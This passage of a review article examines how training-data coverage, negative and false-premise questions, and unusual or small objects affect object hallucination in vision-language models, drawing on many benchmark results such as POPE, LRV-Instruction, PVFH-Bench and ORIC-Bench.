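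The paper doesn't report how many real objects the descriptions left out, but GPT-4 rated MiniGPT-4's descriptions for detail on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating was 4.3 with the original data, 4.2 after cleaning, and 4.5 with the added objects, so the decrease in hallucination doesn't seem to come from vaguer descriptions.

The effect of unusual combinations is still somewhat uncertain, because the last dataset also has more examples and more sentences that explicitly name an object. A good control would add the same objects to the scenes where they usually appear. Yu and colleagues came closest to this test when they removed the part of the score that favors unusual combinations. Hallucination then rose in both models, which supports their explanation.

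These results cover two models from 2023, and MiniGPT-4 started with a high error rate. *HII-DPO* (2026) continues with the same idea. It removes a prominent object from a picture, checks whether the rest of the scene still leads a model to mention it, and uses such pictures in preference training, which teaches a model to favor one answer over another.

### Selecting for rare concepts in 2026

A more recent experiment changes the coverage of the whole dataset while keeping the number of examples fixed. In *Mapping the Concept Landscape*, Wu and Ma (2026) selected small subsets of LLaVA-1.5's data that mention as many different concepts (nouns, verbs and descriptive words from the text) as possible. A program repeatedly added the example that contributed the most new concepts, giving more credit for rare concepts and for those that occur with many others. Once one example mentioned a hair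 dryer, later examples earned no credit for it.

They then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each subset. The last column gives the average over eight tests, including POPE, relative to training on all the data.

| Training data | Examples | POPE | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 665,000 | 86.4 | 100% |
| Random selection | 50,000 | 85.7 | 95.7% |
| Selected for concept coverage | 50,000 | 84.8 | 99.0% |
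| Selected for concept coverage | 133,000 | 85.7 | 100.5% |

With 50,000 examples, selecting for coverage gave a much higher average score than random selection, but a POPE score 0.9 points lower. Wu and Ma write that their method matches or slightly exceeds the full-data POPE score with 7.5% of the data, but their table shows a drop from 86.4 to 84.8. The 0.9-point difference could easily be due to chance, and they too report a single POPE score without saying whether it is accuracy or F1. Still, if missing rare concepts were a major cause of the errors POPE measures, the subset with better coverage should have scored higher on POPE than the random one.

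Favoring rare content too heavily can also hurt performance. In a separate test on an object detector trained on COCO, Wu and Ma compared their method with a simpler one that scores each example once, without considering what the other chosen examples already cover. The simpler method did worse, and they suggest that it selected too many rare concepts and too few common ones. The gap grew as the subsets shrank.

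Some filtering methods hardly change the balance. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* selected 70% of LLaVA-1.5's data by how much the image helps with the answer. It kept 63.0% of the examples for common COCO categories and 66.1% for rare ones. Hallucination can also change without any attempt to rebalance the data. Shen and colleagues found that removing the examples that depend least on the image reduced hallucination without lowering the share of real objects mentioned. A study that removes examples with common objects therefore needs to compare its results with those from removing the same number of examples in other ways.

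There is little direct evidence for newer models. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI, trained models built on Qwen3 with data the company had filtered, rebalanced and supplemented with synthetic examples. The 2-billion-parameter model's average over 20 tests rose by 11.7 percentage points, but POPE wasn't among them. The closest result comes from 15 questions about things that weren't in the picture, such as the time on a clock in a scene with no clock. The model trained on the new data did better on 7, worse on 4 and equally well on 4. If the two models were equally good, there would be about a 27% chance of a result at least this favorable on the 11 questions where they differed.

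In the same paper, scores from three training runs of the 2-billion-parameter model on the original data had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, averaged over the 20 tests. The figure may be different for LLaVA-1.5 and POPE, but researchers need several runs before they can attribute a change of a few tenths of a point to the data.

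## How much depends on asking about absent objects?

Asking about more of the objects in an image may not reduce hallucination if the questions mention only objects that are there. If a developer adds a thousand training questions like "Is there a bicycle in the image?" and the answer is always yes, a model can get them all right by answering yes without using the image. A model does need the image to answer "What color is the bicycle?", but from such questions it still learns that an object is present whenever a question mentions it.

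The original LLaVA behaved much as this would predict. Li and colleagues found that it said yes to 95% of POPE's random questions, half of which were about absent objects. Their figures imply that it said yes for 99.8% of the present objects and 91% of the absent ones.

Researchers call this tendency yes-bias. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) measures it as

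$$\text{yes-bias} = \text{share of yes answers} - \text{share of questions whose right answer is yes}$$

On POPE, where the right answer is yes for half of the questions, a model's yes-bias is the share of absent objects it reports minus the share of present objects it denies, divided by two. LLaVA's yes-bias was about 45 percentage points on the random questions. A model that hallucinates and misses objects equally often has no yes-bias, even if it makes many errors.

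The bias also depends on which absent objects the questions name. InternVL3.5-8B, a 2025 model, had a yes-bias of about 2 points with random absent objects and 10 points with frequent ones, going by the scores that Zhang, Liu and colleagues report.

### Training only on present objects

A recent experiment comes close to testing this directly. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the position, color, number and parts of objects. All the objects were present in the images, and none of the questions asked for a yes or no answer.

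On POPE's adversarial questions, the model's share of yes answers rose from 43% to 62%. The reported scores imply that the share of absent objects it wrongly reported as present rose from 11% to 35%, while the share of present objects it missed fell from 25% to 11%. These are averages over three training runs. Chodavarapu used a training objective that contrasts right and wrong answers, but training on the right answers alone had nearly the same effect.

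The model can't have learned the habit from answers of "yes", because the training data had none. It may have learned that the objects mentioned in questions are always present, or lost some of its earlier training in saying no. Accuracy on POPE's random questions rose by 2.6 points, so a developer who tested only those questions would have seen an improvement.

Before this extra training, LLaVA-1.5 leaned slightly toward answering no, perhaps partly because its instruction data include older question sets with yes-or-no questions. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) added one such set, VQA-v2, to a LLaVA model's training data, and the model's POPE score rose from 76.0 to 82.0. The paper suggests the yes-or-no format caused the gain. Such sets can supply negative examples even though nobody wrote them to prevent hallucination.

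The instruction data may not be the only source of the bias. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports a high share of yes answers even without an image, and attributes this to the language model's priors. If that is right, negative questions could help even where the instruction data didn't cause the bias.

### LRV-Instruction and the balance of yes and no

LRV-Instruction, first released in 2023, was an early attempt to add negative examples on a large scale. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, had GPT-4 write 400,000 instructions, of which 180,000 are negative. There are three kinds of negative instruction:

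- **Nonexistent objects:** a request to spot a hot air balloon above a tree when there is no balloon.
- **Existing objects with false details:** a question about a woman in blue pants and a pink shirt when the woman in the picture is wearing something else.
- **False knowledge:** a question about a chart or news photograph that gets a name, date or event wrong.

Only the first kind is mainly about absent objects. As with LLaVA's data, GPT-4 worked from text, here mostly Visual Genome's region descriptions and boxes, so it could pick an "absent" object that was in the picture but nobody had described. Ten experts checked 500 sampled examples and found 85% of the answers acceptable.

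Liu, Lin and colleagues also varied the proportion of positive and negative examples. They tested the resulting models on their own evaluation set and had them answer yes or no.

| Positive to negative examples | Accuracy on positive questions | Accuracy on negative questions |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | 97% | 5% |
| 2 to 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 1 to 1 | 92% | 85% |
| 1 to 2 | 87% | 86% |
| All negative | 10% | 98% |

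They take the rising accuracy on negative questions as evidence that hallucination comes from a lack of negative instructions. Accuracy on negative questions alone can't establish this, since a model that always answers no would score 100%. The result for the equal mix is better evidence, because accuracy is high on both kinds of question. Doubling the share of negatives beyond that point raised accuracy by one percentage point on negative questions and lowered it by five on positive ones.

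The test questions came from the same process as the training data, so a model might have learned to recognize the sort of thing GPT-4 makes up. The results on MME, an independent test, are more convincing. After training on LRV-Instruction, mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 55% to 78% on negative questions and from 62% to 69% on positive ones. MiniGPT-4 also improved on both. But the new data also included 220,000 varied positive instructions, so the negative ones may not account for all of the improvement.

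In HalluciDoctor's later comparison, MiniGPT-4 had lower POPE accuracy after training on LRV-Instruction than after training on LLaVA's data. Judging by the scores, it wrongly reported 66% of random absent objects after training on LRV-Instruction, against 37% with LLaVA's data. The reason may be a mismatch in format, since many of LRV-Instruction's negative answers are sentences such as "There is no hot air balloon mentioned in the image", and POPE requires a yes or no. Another possible reason is that GPT-4's absent objects are too far-fetched to be useful practice, but this seems less likely because the gap was widest on the random questions, where far-fetched examples should help most. How each team trained the model could also matter, because another comparison found that LRV-Instruction pushed MiniGPT-4 strongly toward answering no.

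### Questions about a model's own errors

Hu, Tu and Sang make that comparison in *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024), where they argue that negative questions should target the errors a particular model makes. They had MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl describe 2,000 COCO photographs and used an object detector to check which of the named objects were present. MiniGPT-4 most often hallucinated clouds and sky, while mPLUG-Owl most often hallucinated people and cars.

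They then compared these lists with the absent objects GPT-4 chose for LRV-Instruction. GPT-4's 20 most frequent objects had a 40% overlap with MiniGPT-4's and a 20% overlap with mPLUG-Owl's. For one indoor scene, GPT-4 generated a question about a turquoise stuffed giraffe on the couch, which neither model was likely to mention.

A program used the hallucinated and correctly named objects to generate 79,000 training instructions for MiniGPT-4 and 58,000 for mPLUG-Owl. MiniGPT-4's average accuracy across POPE's three versions was 52.8% originally, 69.7% after training on LRV-Instruction and 75.8% after training on these targeted instructions. The corresponding figures for mPLUG-Owl were 58.4%, 65.3% and 67.0%.

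The two kinds of error, calculated from the accuracy and F1 on adversarial questions, give a different picture.

| Model | Extra training data | Present objects denied | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | None | 18% | 79% |
| | LRV-Instruction | 41% | 25% |
| | Targeted | 16% | 37% |
| mPLUG-Owl | None | 81% | 10% |
| | LRV-Instruction | 55% | 22% |
| | Targeted | 27% | 46% |

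On these questions, the models did better with the targeted data than with LRV-Instruction because they missed fewer objects. However, both models reported absent objects as present more often than they did with LRV-Instruction, and mPLUG-Owl did so far more often than before any extra training.

These percentages are rough, because the implied miss rates differ between versions of POPE, although they should match. The starting point for mPLUG-Owl is also odd, since Li and colleagues found that it answered yes at least 96% of the time. Perhaps the two teams interpreted unclear answers differently.

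Results on AMBER favor the targeted data more clearly. The reported scores are consistent only if all of AMBER's existence questions have the same right answer, and the questions appear to be about absent objects. MiniGPT-4 answered 57% of them correctly before further training, 62% after training on LRV-Instruction and 89% after training on the targeted data. For mPLUG-Owl, the figures were 22%, 49% and 77%.

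Hu, Tu and Sang also compared the two approaches using the same images and 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples from each. The targeted data again did better, so differences in images or quantity don't explain the result. But the advantage may come from the wording of the questions rather than the choice of objects, because the targeted questions use POPE's own template, "Is there a {object} in the image?" A fairer test would put both sets of absent objects into the same template.

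### Which absent objects should the questions name?

Absent objects chosen at random are easy to find, but they may teach a model little about the errors it tends to make. After training on LRV-Instruction, mPLUG-Owl answered 86% of POPE's random questions correctly, 73% of the popular ones and 65% of the adversarial ones. Judging from the reported scores, it still said yes to roughly a quarter of random absent objects, half of common ones and nearly two thirds of those that often appear alongside the objects in the image.

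Common objects and objects that often appear with those in the picture are closer to what models hallucinate, which is why *THRONE*'s training lists include plausible absent objects. Questions about absent objects that look like something in the picture give a model a different kind of practice. It can reject a giraffe in a living room from context alone, but to tell a newspaper from a magazine, it has to know what both look like. A dataset that rarely covers magazines would give it little chance to learn this, so negative questions and object coverage depend on each other when objects look alike.

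Harder negatives are also more likely to be wrong, as POPE's mislabeled questions about common absent objects show. Targeted questions can be mislabeled too. If a model correctly mentions a small bicycle and the detector misses it, the training answer will be that there is no bicycle. Errors like this would teach the model to deny the presence of objects that the data already cover poorly.

### How negative questions could increase misses

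Training on questions about absent objects can make a model answer no too often, especially for rare objects, even when the training answers are correct. Equal numbers of yes and no answers overall don't guarantee a balance for each object. For example, *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* uses two yes questions and two no questions per image, with objects from COCO's 80 categories, which balances the answers for each image but not necessarily for each object.

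As an illustration, take 10,000 photographs that each show three of the 80 categories. Each photograph gets one question about a random present object and one about a random absent object. If people are in 5,000 photographs and hair dryers in 20, the expected numbers of questions are:

| Object | Right answer yes | Right answer no | Share of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1,667 | 65 | 96% |
| Hair dryer | 7 | 130 | 5% |

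The dataset is perfectly balanced overall, but a model could do well on these questions by always answering yes about people and no about hair dryers. It would hallucinate people and miss hair dryers, the two errors that negative questions are supposed to help it avoid. Asking about common objects when they are absent would reduce the imbalance for people. For hair dryers, a developer could ask no more negative questions than positive ones, or find more photographs with hair dryers.

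There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that measures misses on rare objects after training with different proportions of negative questions. Overall figures show that misses can be a serious problem. *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization* (2024) reports a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 72.8% for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's random questions about COCO. The model therefore missed 27% of the present objects and wrongly reported 6% of the absent ones as present. A different decoding method reduced the same model's misses to 17%, so the balance between yes and no doesn't depend on training alone.

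Training on wrong answers doesn't have to increase misses. In *Reflective Instruction Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 115,000 instructions, each with a right answer, at least one wrong answer and explanations of why each is right or wrong. They trained an early LLaVA model on this dataset and part of LLaVA's original data. Compared with training on the right answers alone, adding the explanations reduced the share of adversarial absent objects that the model reported from 31% to 25%, while misses stayed at about 16%.

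The explanations account for only a small part of the gain. The model's average POPE score rose from 71.1 to 83.8 with the full method, and to about 82.8 without the explanations. For LLaVA-1.5, the full method made almost no difference (86.6 before and 86.4 after).

### Questions that assume the object is there

People usually don't ask whether an object exists before asking about it. A question such as "Where is the magazine?" contains a false premise if there is no magazine, and the model has to notice this without being asked. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) treats noticing the false premise as a different task from answering a yes-or-no question about whether an object exists. An early test of this ability, *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2023), used open questions with answers such as "none" or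 "nothing". Models that did better on ordinary questions didn't necessarily do better on these.

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combines false premises with absent objects that look like ones in the photograph. For each of 258 COCO photographs, a model picked a visible object and a lookalike that wasn't there, such as a newspaper and a magazine. The benchmark has four questions per photograph. The table shows the average accuracy of ten models, including Qwen3.5-Plus and Llama 4 Scout.

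| Question | Example object | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the present object there? | Newspaper | 97.4% |
| Is the absent lookalike there? | Magazine | 77.8% |
| False premise about an ordinary absent object | Television | 72.8% |
| False premise about the absent lookalike | Magazine | 43.5% |

The models nearly always recognized the present object but accepted more than half of the false premises about lookalikes. Even the best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, accepted a quarter of them. Accuracy on false-premise questions was 29 points lower for lookalikes than for ordinary absent objects, or 28 points lower when another language model graded the answers.

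Five of the models can also reason step by step before answering. With reasoning, their average accuracy on direct questions about lookalikes rose from 79% to 81%, but on false premises about lookalikes it fell from 61% to 40%. In more than two thirds of the false-premise errors made while reasoning, the model had correctly answered that the same object was absent when asked about it directly. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote in its reasoning that there was no license plate in the picture but that it had to answer anyway, then answered that the plate was to the right of a street sign.

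A gap in object coverage probably doesn't explain errors of that kind, because the model had already detected that the object was missing. Yes-or-no training questions may not help much either, since they never require a model to challenge a question's premise. Some datasets meant to reduce hallucination leave out questions with false premises. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) describes one such dataset, with 1.3 million examples, and lists this omission among its limitations.

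Another option is to check the premise separately. In *Grounding the Ungroundable*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) used one model to answer questions and a second, without access to the answer, to check whether the object was there. On VistaQA, where 27% of the questions are about something absent, their system scored 54.7, compared with 45.5 for the best published system. Most of the gain came from false-premise questions, and the method required no new training data.

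## Do coverage gaps also make models less robust?

Vision-language models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.2, make more mistakes about objects that are small or out of their usual setting. Gaps in the instruction data could contribute to this, but the studies of these failures don't measure object coverage, so the link is only an inference.

Robustness here means staying accurate when objects are small, peripheral or in unexpected places, which is different from rarely hallucinating on familiar scenes. LLaVA-1.6-13B and Qwen3-VL-8B both score about 88 on POPE, but 74 and 80 respectively on a test of unexpected objects.

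### Unexpected objects and missing ones

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) built that test, ORIC-Bench, from 1,000 COCO photographs. It has 1,000 questions about present objects and 1,000 about absent ones.

To choose the present objects, they ranked the objects in each photo by area and considered only the smaller half. They gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, without the photo, and had it guess whether a smaller object was there too. If GPT-5 guessed no, the smaller object counted as unexpected. One example is a train in an office, which GPT-5 missed even when it saw the photo.

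To choose which absent objects to ask about, they found the most similar other photograph and used CLIP to score how well each absent category matched it. They used the best matches for the negative questions. In a photograph of a baseball field, for instance, GPT-5 reported a sports ball that wasn't there.

The table compares scores on POPE and ORIC-Bench. F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a model that always answers yes gets 33 instead of the 67 it would get with POPE's usual F1. The last two systems are object detectors.

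| System | POPE | ORIC-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0 | 79.6 |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.7 | 76.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 88.1 | 74.4 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 85.0 | 72.5 |
| OWLv2 | 86.5 | 72.0 |

Label errors probably explain little of the drop. Li, Ling and colleagues checked 300 questions by hand and found six faulty, although they judged another 125 to be only borderline cases of an object that clashes with its scene. Qwen3-VL scored 78.6 on 200 questions that people relabelled, close to its score on the full test.

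*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) reports a similar pattern for photographs with an object edited in. The rest of the scene helped models identify the object when it belonged there and interfered when it didn't.

### Is it the setting or the size?

Li, Ling and colleagues argue that unexpected settings, not size, cause most of the drop. Their first evidence comes from 50 POPE questions in which they kept each photograph and its right answer but changed the object asked about, for example from a baseball bat to a vehicle. Four models' scores fell from 96–100 to about 60. They conclude that visual difficulty can't be the reason, because the photographs were identical. But the new objects may have been smaller or harder to see.

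Li, Ling and colleagues later compared the two kinds of question separately. They replaced randomly chosen objects with either unexpected objects that were present or plausible objects that were absent, and measured the effect of each change.

| System | Present objects denied: random | Unexpected | Absent objects reported: random | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 28% | 4% | 16% |
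| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17% | 26% | 3% | 16% |
| InternVL3-9B | 19% | 31% | 2% | 18% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 5% | 8% | 15% | 47% |

An absent object has no size, so the increase in hallucination must come from how well the object fits the scene. The increase in misses is harder to interpret because the unexpected objects are all among the smaller half of the objects in each photograph, while the random ones can be any size.

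The results by size help here. On POPE, Qwen3-VL confirmed 80.0% of small objects, 89.7% of medium ones and 96.4% of large ones. ORIC-Bench has more small objects and fewer large ones. If that were the only difference, Qwen3-VL would confirm

$$0.448 \times 80.0 + 0.412 \times 89.7 + 0.140 \times 96.4 \approx 86.3\%$$

of its present objects. It confirmed 74.6%, so something other than size probably accounts for most of the extra misses. The unexpected setting is the obvious candidate, but three size bands are coarse, and the chosen objects may also be more hidden or less typical of their category.

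None of this shows that instruction data are responsible. ORIC-Bench uses COCO's 80 categories, which are common in many instruction datasets, so a shortage of rare categories probably isn't the cause. A shortage of questions about background objects, or about familiar objects in odd places, would be a better explanation. Nobody has counted such questions in these models' training data, and OpenAI doesn't publish the data for GPT-5.

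The detectors are evidence that instruction data can't be the whole cause. They don't learn from visual instruction data, yet their scores fell by 12 to 15 points. Grounding DINO reported nearly half of the plausible absent objects as present. The way Li, Ling and colleagues chose those objects may also matter, because objects that CLIP rates as plausible could be especially likely to cause errors in models that use CLIP as their image encoder.

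Other evidence suggests that hallucinations come from the language model. *NoLan* (2026) examined cases in which LLaVA hallucinated on POPE and reports that CLIP alone could accurately detect whether the object was there. LLaVA's answers in these cases were also closer to those its language model gave without the picture. These were familiar COCO scenes, though, so the same may not hold for unusual ones.

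### Training on misleading scenes

Li, Ling and colleagues also tried a remedy, using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 new questions of the same kind. Half were about unexpected objects and half about plausible but absent ones, and the photographs came from COCO's training set. The model wrote eight answers to each question, with its reasoning, and each answer earned one point for being correct and one for having the right format. Training then made the answers that scored above the average for that question more likely.

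The ORIC-Bench score rose from 79.6 to 82.8. Most of the gain came from fewer hallucinations, as the share of absent objects reported as present fell from 15.3% to 10.2%. The share of present objects reported as absent fell only from 25.5% to 24.1%, even though 300 of the training questions were about unexpected present objects. If a lack of practice with such objects caused the misses, 300 questions may have been too few to fix it.

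The benefits outside ORIC-Bench are uncertain. On 200 questions from AMBER, the score rose from 87.5 to 90.5, or about six questions. On 200 questions from HallusionBench, a test with visual illusions and figures, the score barely changed. There was also no comparison with a model trained in the same way on 600 ordinary questions, so the gains may not have come from the choice of objects.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing whether varied training helps with unfamiliar kinds of scenes. They started with questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and looked for errors caused by a misleading cue, such as ski poles that make a walker look like a skier. They then generated pictures with and without each cue. They kept a case only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

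This left 124 kinds of misleading cue. In 37% of them, the most eye-catching thing in the picture draws the model away from the right answer, for example when the question is about someone sitting in the corner while another person jumps in the middle. Such errors fit the idea that models attend too much to primary objects. Another 33% involve objects that often appear together.

All 15 models did much worse on these cases than on ordinary questions from the same sources. Accuracy fell from 64% to 21% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 85% to 29% for OpenAI's o3. Random guessing would give 41%. The scores are this low partly because every original question was one that GPT-4o had already failed. On the newly generated pictures with the cue, o3 scored 50%.

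Yang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on some kinds of cue and tested it on others. Training on the original questions raised accuracy from 35.2% to 45.6%, and training on the generated pictures raised it to 78.4%. The test covered only about 25 kinds of cue, but the 43-point gain is too large to dismiss as noise.

It is less clear what the model learned. Training penalized the obvious answer in every example, so the model may have learned to discount whatever stands out. That would improve its accuracy on misleading cases but reduce it on ordinary ones, and Yang and colleagues report a 14% loss in overall performance. They conclude that part of models' usual accuracy comes from such shortcuts.

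Some of the errors also disappeared without training. When Yang and colleagues warned the models in the prompt that the picture might contain misleading features, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 51.6% and GPT-4o's rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. A warning can't teach a model what an object looks like, so in these cases the models must already have been able to answer correctly.

Augustin and colleagues report that training PaliGemma on the web images that had fooled it reduced its hallucinations. They also found that images that fooled PaliGemma or LLaVA-NeXT often fooled seven other models, including the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. The shared failures could come from similar pretraining, similar image encoders, or overlapping instruction datasets.

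All three remedies train on difficult cases instead of covering more of the objects in ordinary photographs. No published study seems to have broadened object coverage and then tested the model on unusual scenes. Song and colleagues tested rare concepts after rebalancing, but they used science questions, which don't show whether a model can spot an object in an odd place.

### Small and peripheral objects

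*Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 18,204 multiple-choice questions about driving, aerial and underwater pictures. The paper defines an object as small if it covers at most 1,024 pixels, the area of a 32-by-32 square. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall accuracy, 59.0%, followed by InternVL3.5-14B with 58.7%. People scored 82.5%, and guessing would give 25%.

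There are six types of question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the driving scenes.

| Question | People | GPT-5.2 | InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which categories of small object are there? | 76 | 45 | 55 | 43 |
| How many small objects are there? | 76 | 62 | 72 | 66 |
| What category is a given small object? | 90 | 61 | 60 | 50 |
| Where are the small objects in a marked area? | 100 | 46 | 25 | 25 |
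| How many small objects of one category are there? | 81 | 87 | 85 | 82 |
| What is the outermost small object, such as the topmost one? | 86 | 66 | 60 | 61 |

The last question is about peripheral objects, but "peripheral" has a special meaning here. The topmost small object in a street scene might be a traffic light near the middle of the picture, and there may be larger objects above it, which don't count. A sign of 1,000 pixels can be the right answer but one of 1,050 pixels can't, and neither people nor models can distinguish the two sizes.

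GPT-5.2 did better on this question than on most of the others, so peripheral position doesn't seem to be its main difficulty. Two studies of position also found no simple disadvantage for objects near the edge. *CIVET* (2025) placed single shapes in each cell of a nine-by-nine grid, and the cells where models did badly were mostly scattered, though Molmo and LLaVA-NeXT-13B judged shininess better near the center. In *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), most models had trouble with numbers on the right side of an image, although LLaVA-1.5 did not. Models with more training data did better overall but still had weak areas.

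The gap between people and models is also uncertain. The human driving scores are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests that people answered only 21 questions of each type. The location questions may partly test how a model writes coordinates. In driving scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 87% of them correctly, while the larger and newer Qwen3-VL-8B answered 25%.

Image resolution could explain many of the remaining errors, and more instruction data can't restore detail that the encoder never receives. The largest pictures are 4,731 by 2,789 pixels. If a model shrinks one to about 4.2 million pixels, the limit Han and colleagues used in their own training, a 32-by-32 object becomes about 18 by 18. They also resized underwater photographs to make the objects small enough to qualify, which can remove detail in the same way.

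Han and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-2B on 11,226 examples about small objects. This is the closest of these experiments to adding coverage of non-primary objects, and the gains were small.

| Test pictures | All questions, before | After | Outermost-object question, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 42.4 | 44.1 | 41.8 | 45.7 |
| Aerial, VisDrone | 41.0 | 42.0 | 46.7 | 46.5 |
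| Aerial, AI-TOD | 55.5 | 56.3 | 84.6 | 82.9 |
| Aerial, SODA-A | 42.1 | 43.3 | 68.0 | 67.7 |
| Underwater | 53.5 | 54.7 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

Accuracy on the outermost-object question improved only in driving scenes, although the training descriptions state which small object is topmost. If lack of practice were the main problem, these descriptions should have helped more. But the training was limited, because it adjusted only a small set of added parameters and used written descriptions, while the test was multiple choice.

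A model trained on underwater pictures also gained 0.6 points on driving scenes. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn a general skill with small objects. A gain of that size could be due to chance, and training on fish and starfish can't have filled a gap in coverage of traffic signs.

### Moving the object into close-up

Cropping a picture shows whether a model can recognize an object it missed in the full scene. For *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 124 scenes, each with an unusual object off-center among other things. They asked models whether the object was there, showing first the whole scene, then the object with its neighbors, and finally the object alone.

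Most models missed fewer objects as the view narrowed. Averaged over the two closer views, GPT-5.2 found 87.5% of the objects, Claude Opus 4.6 found 88.7% and Gemini 3 Flash found 92.7%. LLaVA-1.5-7B found only 67.9%. These percentages don't account for hallucination, so a model that often says yes has an advantage. InstructBLIP-7B, from 2023, found 89.1%, but it answered yes to 63% of the benchmark's questions, and only 29% of its answers were correct overall.

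Wang, Chen and colleagues also added misleading statements to the prompt, such as "I am certain there is no [object]". Recent commercial models resisted these much better than LLaVA-1.5 did. This part of the benchmark measures how easily a user's claim sways a model, not how strongly the model relies on expectations learned from training data.

The cropping results show that in many of the misses, the model had learned what the object looks like, because it recognized the object in close-up. But cropping changes several things at once. It removes distracting objects and the misleading setting, can give the object more of the encoder's resolution, and turns a non-primary object into a primary one. A model might therefore show this pattern because its training questions were nearly all about primary objects, or because its encoder loses small details.

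Close-ups would therefore be a useful addition to the test images in an experiment that compares training on primary objects with training on background objects. If coverage matters, the model trained on background objects should miss fewer objects in full scenes, but the two models should do about equally well on close-ups. The model trained on background objects would count as more robust only if it also missed fewer objects in unusual scenes.
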